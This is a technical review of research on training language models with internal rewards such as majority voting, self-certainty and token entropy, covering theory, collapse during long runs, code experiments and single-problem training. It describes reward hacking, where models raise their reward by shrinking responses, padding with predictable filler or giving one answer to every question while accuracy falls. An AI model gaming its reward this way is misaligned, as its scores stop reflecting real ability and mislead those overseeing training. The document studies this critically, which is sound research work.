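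With longer outputs, GRPO can learn from the reward, but entropy may not fall at every step. Consider two-token responses, with a reward for low token entropy. The model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. After A, it chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. After B, its next token is certain. Responses that start with B have the higher reward, so training makes B more frequent. The average entropy per token first rises from 0.39 to about 0.49, because the first token becomes harder to predict. It then falls toward zero as the probability of B approaches 1.

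This example also contradicts a broader claim by He et al., who extend their convergence result to other internal rewards, including token entropy but not self-certainty, in what they call a proof sketch. The sketch relies on more probable responses always having higher rewards. In this example, the most probable response starts with A and has probability 0.72, but training eliminates it in favor of one whose initial probability was 0.1. Token entropy rewards favor responses along which the model's next-token distributions have low entropy, and these may not be the responses it gives most often. Majority voting therefore provably sharpens the model toward its initial preference, while token entropy at most tends to do so.

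The third proposition, for length-normalized log-probability, does treat the score as a fixed number. It shows that entropy falls if the score is positively correlated with the log-probability of the whole response. This always holds for responses of equal length, but Zhang and colleagues assert it without proof for the general case, where dividing by length can reverse the order of two responses.

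The part of the claim that still holds is empirical. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, policy entropy fell steadily with all three rewards, and the three curves were similar. Their proofs do not fully explain why GRPO produces this decline.

### Sharpening toward the likeliest response

Huang and colleagues developed the oldest of these theories, which concerns how hard it is to sharpen a model. They score each response by its log-probability under the fixed starting model. They call a model sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it gives the highest-scoring response with high probability. That response is the single most likely text, which may not contain the most frequent answer, because many less likely wordings can share a different answer.

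The main result concerns the number of samples needed. It depends on coverage, defined as the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*\mid x)}$$

where $y^*$ is the most likely response to prompt $x$. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this quantity, up to logarithmic factors. If the likeliest response has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the value is about 5 million. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this limit, and that reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage if it deliberately explores unusual responses and the class of models has suitable structure. They also show that a weaker goal, finding a response almost as likely as the best one, requires much less coverage.

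A majority vote avoids most of this difficulty because it counts all wordings of an answer together. An answer's total probability can easily be 0.4 even when each wording has a probability of one in a million. This may be why groups of eight rollouts are enough for voting to work at all.

Another of their results is that sharpening cannot improve greedy decoding on a prompt once the most likely response has a probability above one half. Each token of that response must then have a conditional probability above one half, so greedy decoding already finds it. Further sharpening on that prompt can still raise the accuracy of sampled responses.

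The theory also shows how much depends on keeping the scorer fixed. With the starting model's log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty toward that model, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

which Chen and colleagues call a power distribution. With $\beta=1$, it squares every probability and rescales. Responses with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 move to 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, and then training has nothing more to gain.

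In RLIF the model usually computes the reward with its current parameters. If the reward is the current policy's own log-probability, the objective on one prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = -(1-\beta)\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{base}}]$$

For any $\beta$ below 1, both terms on the right are largest when the policy always gives the starting model's most likely response. The optimal policy is therefore completely certain, and the penalty only helps determine which response it gives. Intuitor's $\beta$ of 0.005 is far below 1, but this calculation does not directly apply to its reward, self-certainty.

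None of this shows that the most likely response is correct. Huang and colleagues tested this empirically with seven models and six tasks. They sampled 50 responses per problem and kept the most likely one, which often beat greedy decoding.

### What a prompt-by-prompt analysis leaves out

Most of these results describe repeated updates on one prompt. They fit TTRL's run on AIME 2024 fairly well, since the model went through the same 30 questions 80 times, but they don't fit a single pass through a large dataset. In the four-problem test, one update raised the majority answer's share by less than three percentage points, and the share took about 20 updates to reach 80% or more. The default runs of He and colleagues go through about 17,000 problems once, so no problem can lock in through its own updates. If the model still becomes more certain across the whole set, the cause must be updates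 on other problems, which act through the shared parameters. Researchers have since measured this effect directly.

Another experiment by He and colleagues shows how large such effects can be. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, computed the majority-vote rewards once, and made 1,024 updates with those rewards fixed. The reward reached its maximum, which they take as confirmation that training can reach the idealized optimum. But accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this drop, because it covers only the training prompts, and even on those the model would keep its normal ways of writing a solution.

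The analyses also don't distinguish reasoning errors from unfinished responses. The majority-vote update lowers the probability of a response without an extractable answer, just as it does for a response that disagrees with the majority. Suppose that on the seven problems with a correct majority, the remaining 60% of responses are all correct solutions that reach the length limit before stating the answer. Pass@1 on those problems would rise from 0.4 to 1, the same increase as if those responses had given wrong answers.

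## Long training runs in mathematics and code

Internal rewards usually raise accuracy at first. If training continues, accuracy falls, often below the starting model's level, while the reward stays high or keeps rising. Several research groups have found this pattern in mathematics and programming, but they disagree about what causes it and which models can train longest before accuracy falls.

### Majority voting past its peak

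Shafayat and colleagues described the collapse in May 2025, in the paper that introduced SRT. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of problems in turn and tested it on recent AIME and AMC questions outside those sets. When they trained on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, the best accuracy was about as high as with gold rewards. When they trained on the third set, the 17,398 competition problems in DAPO, test accuracy at first rose about as fast as with gold rewards. It peaked around step 400 to 600, at roughly 75% of the level that gold rewards eventually reached, and then fell steeply. Accuracy also collapsed when they trained on MATH for more than two passes.

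As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random tokens and then gave the same final answer to almost every question. This behavior makes every vote unanimous, which earns the maximum reward but causes no updates, so it is hard to escape.

The collapse must have spread between problems through the shared parameters. If training had only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, accuracy would have leveled off near the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. Repetition can't explain the collapse either. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so one pass through DAPO took about 1,090 steps, and accuracy peaked before the model had seen any problem twice.

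In March 2026, He and colleagues reported the same rise and fall in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained it on DAPO with 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. At first, training on majority-vote rewards matched or beat training on gold rewards on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

He and colleagues also measured what they call Reward Accuracy, the share of rollouts that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key. It fell along with test accuracy. More of the rewards on the training problems were therefore wrong, so the model was not just failing to apply what it had learned to new questions.

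### Settings that delay the collapse

To check whether badly chosen settings cause the collapse, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of rollouts and the size of each update for five internal rewards. Nearly every combination eventually lost accuracy. With majority voting, a KL penalty of $\beta=0.005$ delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. A temperature of 1.2 delayed it longer than the default of 1.0 but lowered peak accuracy. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around step 1,000, after nearly four passes through the data.

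Larger groups of rollouts made the model collapse sooner, even though they make each vote more reliable. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for the whole pass of about 270 steps. He and colleagues think that larger groups strengthen the majority's signal. A better explanation may be that small groups agree unanimously more often, and a unanimous vote doesn't sharpen the model further. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.9, eight rollouts all agree 43% of the time, but 32 all agree only 3% of the time. Large groups therefore keep sharpening the model on problems where it is already nearly certain.

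Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates made training collapse within 20 steps. He et al. blame outdated rewards, since the later updates in each batch use scores from an earlier version of the policy. But 20 of these steps contain 1,280 updates, more than the most stable run made before it collapsed, so the number of updates may matter as much as the age of the rewards.

A comparison of training sets of different sizes also varied the length of training. After one pass, the models trained on 40,000 and 56,000 problems showed clear signs of reward hacking, while those trained on 8,000 and 17,000 did not. At 64 problems per step, one pass through the largest set takes about seven times as many steps as one through the smallest. The models trained on the larger sets may have done worse only because they trained for longer.

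He and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. Their experiments support a slightly weaker claim, that none of the usual settings reliably prevents it. Self-certainty was a partial exception, since it did not collapse with a KL penalty or at any number of rollouts, at least over one pass, but it produced little improvement.

### How each reward fails

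The five rewards in this study failed in three ways: gradual decline, shrinking responses and repetition. The formulas explain much of the difference.

| Reward | How it can rise without better answers | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | More rollouts give the same wrong answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Unlikely tokens become even less likely | Gradual decline |
| Response probability | Responses become shorter | Very short responses |
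| Token entropy | Responses gain predictable text | Repetition |
| Log-probability divided by length | Responses gain predictable text | Repetition |

The response-probability reward favors short responses so strongly that the model learns to leave out its working. A bare answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, earns over half a million times the reward of a 300-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.95.

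He et al. suggest correcting this reward for length, for example by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. But the logarithm of that mean is the length-normalized log-probability in the table's last row, so the two rewards rank responses identically. The correction would probably stop responses from shrinking but make them repetitive instead.

Both rewards that led to repetition are averages over tokens, so the model can keep raising them by adding predictable filler until it reaches the length limit.

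Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so it rewards neither short responses nor padding. Self-certainty is harder to explain, because it is also an average over tokens. He et al. suggest that comparing the model's distribution with a uniform one makes the reward less aggressive. Alternatively, self-certainty may mostly measure how little probability the model gives to tokens it would never write anyway. Raising self-certainty might then change the text only slightly, which would also fit the lack of improvement in these runs.

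*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reports runs with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty rose, rather than declining gradually, while accuracy on MATH fell to zero. How training fails therefore depends on the model and settings as well as the formula.

### Gains that end within 20 updates

In *No Free Lunch* (June 2025), Zhang and colleagues trained several Qwen models on the 7,500 MATH training problems with self-certainty, token entropy or length-normalized log-probability. Their settings were close to Intuitor's, with 128 problems per update, eight rollouts per problem and a KL penalty of $\beta=0.005$. They tested each model every 20 updates. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

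| Model | Reward | Test | Start | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token entropy | MATH500 | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
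| Qwen3-4B | Token entropy | AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 42.3 | 38.5 | 30.8 |

Qwen2.5-3B shows the typical pattern, improving by update 20 but scoring below its starting level by update 60. It did even worse with the other two rewards, with training collapsing within 20 updates for log-probability and within 40 for token entropy. The instruct version lost accuracy on both MATH500 and GSM8K with all three rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose earlier training included much more mathematics, was still improving on MATH500 after 80 updates.

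The two rows for Qwen3-4B come from the same training run, yet one score rises while the other falls. The AIME scores are multiples of 1/26, so the drop from 50.0% to 30.8% is only five questions. Still, different length limits may explain the split. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per response on MATH500 and GSM8K but 20,480 on AIME. A model that learns to write less will finish more of its MATH500 answers within the limit. On AIME it usually has enough room already, so reasoning less may only lower its score.

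In one example from the paper, the problem is to find the smallest rotation that brings a regular pentagon back to its original position. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B works out the correct answer, 72 degrees, but then keeps rechecking it until it reaches the length limit. After 40 updates with token entropy, the model gives 72 as its final answer and stops.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that internal rewards help base models but not instruct models. Their evidence about instruct models is thin, since their tables list only one. They also call Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B base models, whereas He and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B as instruction-aligned and use a separate Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The long self-questioning in the pentagon example fits He and colleagues' description. If that description is right, a model that could already follow instructions improved from 58.7% to 74.8% on MATH500 in 40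 updates with token entropy as the reward, although the length limit may account for much of the gain.

### The entropy explanation and the merging experiment

Zhang and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to the loss of entropy. They count 14 "transitional words", such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", that often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. A model tends to have high entropy where it writes these words, so certainty rewards make them rarer. At first this stops the model from endlessly doubting correct answers, but later the model also stops checking wrong ones. In one of their examples, a model trained for 80 updates adds 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5, gets −5 instead of −13, and submits the result without checking it.

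The word counts fit the rise in accuracy better than the fall. In Qwen2.5-3B, their frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.003 in the first 40 updates and was still 0.003 after 80. But MATH500 accuracy fell by another seven points between updates 40 and 80, so something else must have contributed. The study doesn't test whether restoring the words would restore the accuracy.

To test the role of entropy more directly, Zhang and colleagues built a series of models between a base model and its instruct version by averaging their parameters:

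$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained each model with self-certainty rewards.

| Share of instruct weights, $r$ | Initial entropy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
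| 1 (instruct model) | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The models with higher initial entropy improved, and the others did not. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because all six have the same architecture and come from the same family. But merging changes more than entropy. A model with more instruct weights probably follows formatting instructions better from the start, so it has less to gain from learning them. Most of Qwen2.5-3B's early improvement came from answering in the correct format.

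Raising the sampling temperature increases entropy without changing the model's weights. He et al. tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using self-certainty as the reward. At a temperature of 1.2, entropy stayed high throughout training, but test scores were lower than at 1.0, so high entropy alone isn't enough to improve them.

### Why some models last longer

He and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about base models. They trained two pairs of models on DAPO with majority-vote rewards. In the Qwen pair, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B had collapsed by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned long reasoning from examples written by DeepSeek-R1, kept its Reward Accuracy above 80% throughout. In the Llama pair, the base model failed by step 40, while the fine-tuned version improved before it also collapsed. Both base models did worse than their fine-tuned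 partners despite starting with higher entropy. He and colleagues therefore regard falling entropy as a consequence of sharpening and think that initial entropy cannot predict whether sharpening will succeed.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues measure how much a model gains, while He and colleagues mainly measure how long it can train before collapsing. A base model can gain a lot in 20 updates, partly by learning to present its answers, and still collapse sooner. The rewards also differ, since the merging experiment used self-certainty and the comparison of model pairs used majority voting.

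Fine-tuning did not always delay collapse. In a wider comparison by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached complete agreement among its rollouts by step 180, just like the base model, while the distilled model and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed at 30% to 60% agreement. All the Llama models eventually collapsed, though the instruct version lasted longest. The Qwen results suggest that strong preparation in mathematics matters more than instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the model that kept improving in their study.

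He and colleagues argue that a model lasts longer in training if its confident answers already tend to be correct at the start. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* similarly says that entropy rewards are informative if the starting model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness. It also notes that these rewards are sensitive to the model's initial entropy.

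This explanation is more convincing than one based on entropy alone because it accounts for the direction of the change as well as its size. Initial entropy limits how much a model can be sharpened, while the link between confidence and correctness determines whether the sharpening helps. But He and colleagues mostly infer the strength of that link from how long a model trains before it collapses, which makes the argument somewhat circular. A stricter test would measure how often each model's majority answers were correct before training and check whether that predicted the time to collapse.

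In two comparisons, the larger model collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed much sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3B version. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the rewards. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect that scale alone will prevent collapse.

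### Certainty rewards on programming problems

Jin and colleagues did a similar study of code in June 2026. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems with four certainty rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, length-normalized log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. For comparison, they trained it with gold rewards from running the programs on test cases. Each step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, so one pass through the problems took about 105 steps. Responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and the default setup had no KL penalty.

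On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, the token-entropy run's accuracy peaked at 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% for gold rewards at step 100. With 279 problems in the test, the standard error is about two points, so token entropy had no clear lead even at its best. Self-certainty peaked at about 15% near step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. As with SRT, accuracy peaked before the model had seen any problem twice.

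Responses changed a great deal under the certainty rewards but much less under gold rewards.

| | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Gold rewards, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | About 7,300 | 731–1,049 | About 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

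According to Jin and colleagues, the responses shrink because shorter ones earn higher certainty scores. All four rewards are averages over tokens, so length alone does not change them, but a shorter response could score higher if the model is less certain while reasoning than while writing the program. Suppose a response has 6,500 tokens of reasoning with an average log-probability of −0.4, followed by 500 tokens of code with an average of −0.1. The average for the whole response is −0.38. If the model skips the reasoning and writes the same code with the same probabilities, the average rises to −0.1.

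Averaged rewards can also favor very long responses. In the longer default runs, training with three of the four rewards ended with responses of about 8,000 tokens or more, close to the limit, and with entropy near zero. If these figures and those in the table are both right, responses first shrank to about a thousand tokens and later expanded. Runs with 8 or 12 rollouts ended with short responses under the same three rewards, so the same formula can lead to responses that are too short or too long.

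#### Confidence in right and wrong programs

After about one pass through the training data, Jin and colleagues compared the certainty scores of correct and incorrect programs. Training with self-certainty raised both. The increase alone would do no harm, because GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same problem. However, the two sets of scores also overlapped more than in the model trained with gold rewards, on all four measures, so higher certainty was weaker evidence that a program was correct. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse for Intuitor on MATH500, where the trained model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than that of a model trained with gold rewards. The two studies used different subjects and starting models, so neither settles whether internal rewards generally weaken the link between certainty and correctness.

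Jin and colleagues trained the 1.5B model again with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and also tested a reward that assigned scores at random. After this training, the model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench v5 with the random reward, 14.5% with the best certainty reward and 18.5% with gold rewards. On AIME 2024, it scored higher with the random reward than with any of the four certainty rewards.

#### Resuming with gold rewards

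Certainty rewards could still be useful if they prepared a model for training with gold rewards. To test this, Jin and colleagues took models from different points in the certainty-reward runs and trained them for another 40 steps with gold rewards. The table gives the resulting LiveCodeBench v5 scores in percent. A model trained with gold rewards from the beginning scored 15.4%.

| First reward | Switch at step 50 | Switch at step 105 |
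|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Token entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Top-two gap | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Log-probability | 14.3 | 13.9, then 12.9 |

Switching early did little harm but didn't improve on gold rewards alone, though it might still save some test cases. After a late switch, the self-certainty model recovered poorly, and the log-probability model improved briefly before declining. The other two models came within half a point of their early-switch scores.

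Jin and colleagues blame low entropy for the poor recovery. When entropy is low, rollouts are nearly identical, so they earn the same gold reward and cause no update. Low entropy can't be the whole explanation, because the self-certainty and token-entropy models had almost the same entropy at step 105 (about 0.14 and 0.13), yet only the token-entropy model recovered well.

#### Comparison with Intuitor's code results

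Intuitor had produced longer responses and raised Qwen2.5-3B's LiveCodeBench score by six points. Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the contrast. Qwen2.5-3B had to learn to write valid Python and to reason before writing the program. The distilled model could already do both, so it had little to gain from better presentation. Its responses were also close to the length limit and contained a lot of reasoning that training could remove.

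The KL penalty may also have contributed, since Intuitor's code gain disappeared without it. But with the same penalty weight as Intuitor's ($\beta=0.005$), the distilled model's self-certainty run still fell from a peak of 15.0% to 13.0% by step 80, when its responses were about 1,460 tokens long.

One result from Jin and colleagues looks more like Intuitor's. When they trained Qwen3-4B with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, self-certainty reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 34.6% for gold rewards, and kept its lead through step 105. They attribute this to the model's greater capacity, but size alone can't explain it, because the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct collapsed under all four certainty rewards. On the newer problems in version 6, self-certainty and gold rewards scored about the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Perhaps somewhat shorter reasoning allowed more answers to fit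 within the length limit, but they did not test this.

#### More updates and higher temperatures

Reusing each batch of rollouts for three rounds of updates improved results when the reward came from an answer key (gold rewards) but worsened them when it came from the model's own certainty (token entropy). With looser clipping as well, training on gold rewards reached 17.8%, while training on token entropy fell to 8.3%, its worst result in any setting.

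Jin and colleagues recommend limiting certainty rewards to the early stages of training, with a moderate number of rollouts and a high sampling temperature. Their results support stopping early but not using a high temperature. For all four rewards, the runs at a temperature of 1.2 finished with lower accuracy than those at 0.8. It is also unclear whether fewer rollouts help with self-certainty, because the runs with 8 and 12 rollouts stopped by step 80, while the run with 16 continued to step 200.

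### Using the collapse to choose a model

He et al. propose using the collapse to choose a starting model for reinforcement learning with gold rewards, which is expensive and helps some models much more than others. They suggest training each candidate with majority-vote rewards and recording its Model Collapse Step, the step at which Reward Accuracy falls below 1%. Models that collapse later should gain more from gold rewards.

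This threshold marks an almost complete failure. If eight rollouts give eight different wrong answers, the vote wrongly rewards one of them, but the other seven correctly get a reward of 0, so Reward Accuracy is still 87.5%. Reward Accuracy approaches zero only when nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers, as happened at the end of SRT, when the model gave the same answer to almost every problem.

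He and colleagues tested the idea on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They compared each model's collapse step with its improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with gold rewards. Models that collapsed later generally gained more. The collapse step also predicted this improvement better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training, a common estimate of a model's potential.

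To reduce the compute needed for the test, the researchers made the models collapse sooner by updating on one problem at a time. The order of the models stayed roughly the same. Three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. With only seven models in two distinct groups, the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the groups, so it provides little evidence that the method can rank similar models.

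The reported saving also depends on the batch size. He et al. calculate that training all seven models with gold rewards takes 6.66 billion tokens. They put the quick collapse runs, which last 662 steps in total, at 1.19 billion tokens, or 5.6 times fewer. This assumes 32 problems per step, but their experiments use 64 by default. With 64, the collapse runs would take 2.37 billion tokens, or 2.8 times fewer than training with gold rewards.

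He and colleagues also say that the method needs no correct answers. This is true of training, but calculating Reward Accuracy requires them because it compares the vote's rewards with gold rewards. A user without an answer key could watch for the point at which all rollouts agree, but rollouts also agree when they are all correct.

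## Training on single problems and small sets of problems

When a model trains on thousands of problems, it is hard to tell whether its answer to a given problem changed because of updates on that problem or on others. When it trains on a single problem, any change in its answers to that problem is a direct effect, and any change in its answers to other problems is spillover. A model can also learn little new mathematics from a very small training set, so a large gain on unseen problems must come mainly from abilities it already had.

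### One problem at a time

He et al. picked 25 MATH500 problems at random and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately. The reward was length-normalized log-probability, a certainty reward. Each run made 100 passes over its problem with eight rollouts per pass, for a total of 800 responses. They tracked whether greedy decoding gave the right answer and whether the rollout with the highest reward was right.

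The greedy answer switched between right and wrong on only three of the 25 problems. Problems 76 and 131 went from wrong to right, and problem 420 went from right to wrong, for a net gain of one correct answer. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its initial preference. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the share of problems that switch runs from about 3% to 31%.

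The direction of the change depended on whether the rollouts that earned the highest reward were right. On problems 76 and 131, the most confident rollout was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong, so training pulled the model toward the right answer. On problem 420, the most confident rollout alternated between right and wrong. A certainty reward can therefore correct a mistake only if the model is already more confident in its right solutions to that problem than in its wrong ones.

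Greedy decoding does not show how often the model gives each answer when it samples, so pass@1 may have risen a lot on some of the 22 unchanged problems and fallen on some where the greedy answer was wrong.

### Spillover to two unseen problems

To measure how training on one problem affects answers to others, He and colleagues trained the same model on six other MATH500 problems, again one at a time. They chose problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, so training mostly reinforced errors. They then tested each model on problems 76 and 131. With greedy decoding, the answers to both problems were wrong at first but became correct during training.

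This is good evidence that reinforcing a wrong answer to one problem can improve the answer to another. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, because problems 76 and 131 were favorable choices. The model had already learned to answer each correctly when trained on it alone, so its confidence was known to favor the right answers. A fairer test would have included problem 420, or problems that the model initially got right and could have started getting wrong.

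The similar results also suggest a general cause. It is hard to see what six wrong solutions to different problems could teach a model about two others. A general increase in certainty, or a habit of finishing answers properly, could produce similar results whichever problem the model trained on.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models on single logic puzzles. Accuracy rose on the training puzzle and on others of the same type, but not on other types.

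### How many problems it takes to collapse

He and colleagues next trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of DAPO. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so a larger subset meant fewer repetitions of each problem but the same amount of training. In their comparison of whole datasets, models had trained longer on larger sets.

| Problems in the set | Passes over each problem | Result |
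|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

The three smallest settings were repeated with three random seeds. All of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Repeating the same training problems can't be the cause of the collapse, since the runs that repeated them most were stable. With 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely, and accuracy on the training problems stayed high.

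### Does a small set change the model only locally?

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set leads to "localized overfitting", in which the model learns isolated facts about a few problems and otherwise stays the same. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512.

These figures are a weak test of the explanation, because the researchers measured each run's divergence only on its own training problems. Local overfitting should change the model a lot on those problems and little elsewhere, but they found a fairly small change on the training problems and did not measure the change elsewhere. Their later small-set runs also improved on other benchmarks, which counts against a purely local change, since that would leave AIME scores the same.

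The value of 0.057 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which compares the probabilities of whole responses. If a model gives an answer with probability $p$ before training and always gives it afterward, the divergence over whole responses must be at least $\log(1/p)$. A value of 0.057 would require $p$ to be about 0.94 on average, leaving almost no room for the rise in agreement. The figure is more likely an average per token. Over a 500-token response, it would then add up to 28.5, a large change that would make a typical response over a trillion times more probable.

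A simpler explanation is that training on a small set soon stops producing updates. A unanimous vote causes no update, and these runs had no KL penalty that could change the model instead. A model that trains on the same 32 problems at every step soon produces unanimous votes on all of them, and training practically stops. With 512 problems, the model sees each one only once every 16 steps, so many continue to produce split votes for longer and keep changing the shared parameters.

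Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, developed a mathematical model of how this could end in collapse. It has $N$ problems with two possible answers each. The model's preference on problem $i$ is a logit

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sharing. The shared part could be a habit such as favoring a particular number. On average, training changes the logit at the rate

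$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ is the average push from a majority vote toward the currently preferred answer, and $\langle F\rangle$ is its average over all problems. If the model prefers each answer on half the problems, the pushes cancel and $\langle F\rangle$ is zero. But a small imbalance grows as long as most problems are undecided, which for votes of three means probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79. Doubling $N$ makes each problem settle half as fast, which gives the imbalance twice as long to grow. Above a critical number of problems, they all end up with the same answer, much as they did in SRT's collapse.

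In Ding's simulations, the critical number ranged from 60 to 8,740, depending on the strength of the sharing and the model's initial confidence. Ding found more direct evidence in a small Transformer that compared sums of digits. It never collapsed when its design removed the shared direction, and it collapsed again when Ding restored a strong enough one. But forecasts based on the untrained network's measurements were right 71% of the time, no more often than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the 512-problem result.

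### Training on wrong majority answers

If training on small sets is stable only because the majority answers are mostly right, it should collapse when they are wrong. He et al. tested this by sampling 64 responses to each DAPO problem and selecting 32 problems where the most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained on these problems as in the earlier 32-problem runs.

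Each vote during training used only eight rollouts, so one or two majority answers happened to be right at a few early steps. After step 100, every majority answer was wrong. Although the rollouts increasingly agreed, the model did not collapse, and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. The paper plots these gains but gives no final numbers.

This result shows that the model can improve on other problems without learning correct answers to its training problems. Part of the reason may be that unfinished responses correctly get no reward even when the majority answer is wrong. Training could then teach the model to finish its responses, which would help on any benchmark. Another possibility is that right and wrong labels produce similar gradients. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would have helped show whether the votes mattered.

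Experiments with larger sets suggest that wrong labels eventually cause damage. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on all majority labels with training on only the correct ones. Accuracy rose and then fell sharply with all the labels, but stayed stable without the wrong ones. Wrong labels may therefore be necessary for this kind of collapse but not sufficient, since training on 32 problems whose labels were almost all wrong did not cause one.

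The effect may also depend on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,048 problems after replacing some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics with up to 70% of the labels wrong, whereas Llama models got worse once half were wrong. The small-set runs by He and colleagues described so far all used the same Qwen model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

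### Test-time training on AMC

A benchmark's own questions can serve as a small training set, as they did in TTRL's test-time experiments. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and, separately, on all of DAPO, using 40 problems per step in both runs. On AMC, the majority-vote reward and the true accuracy both rose and then leveled off. Scores on AIME 2024 also improved, so training did more than make the model's answers to the 40 AMC questions more consistent. In the DAPO run, performance rose and then fell, as it usually does.

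They also measured how much test-time training can improve on majority voting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% before training with a majority vote over 1,024 responses, and 68.1% after training with a single response. The figures for the 1.5B version were 37.3% and 48.9%. Accuracy above the majority-vote level again suggests that updates on some questions improved the answers to others.

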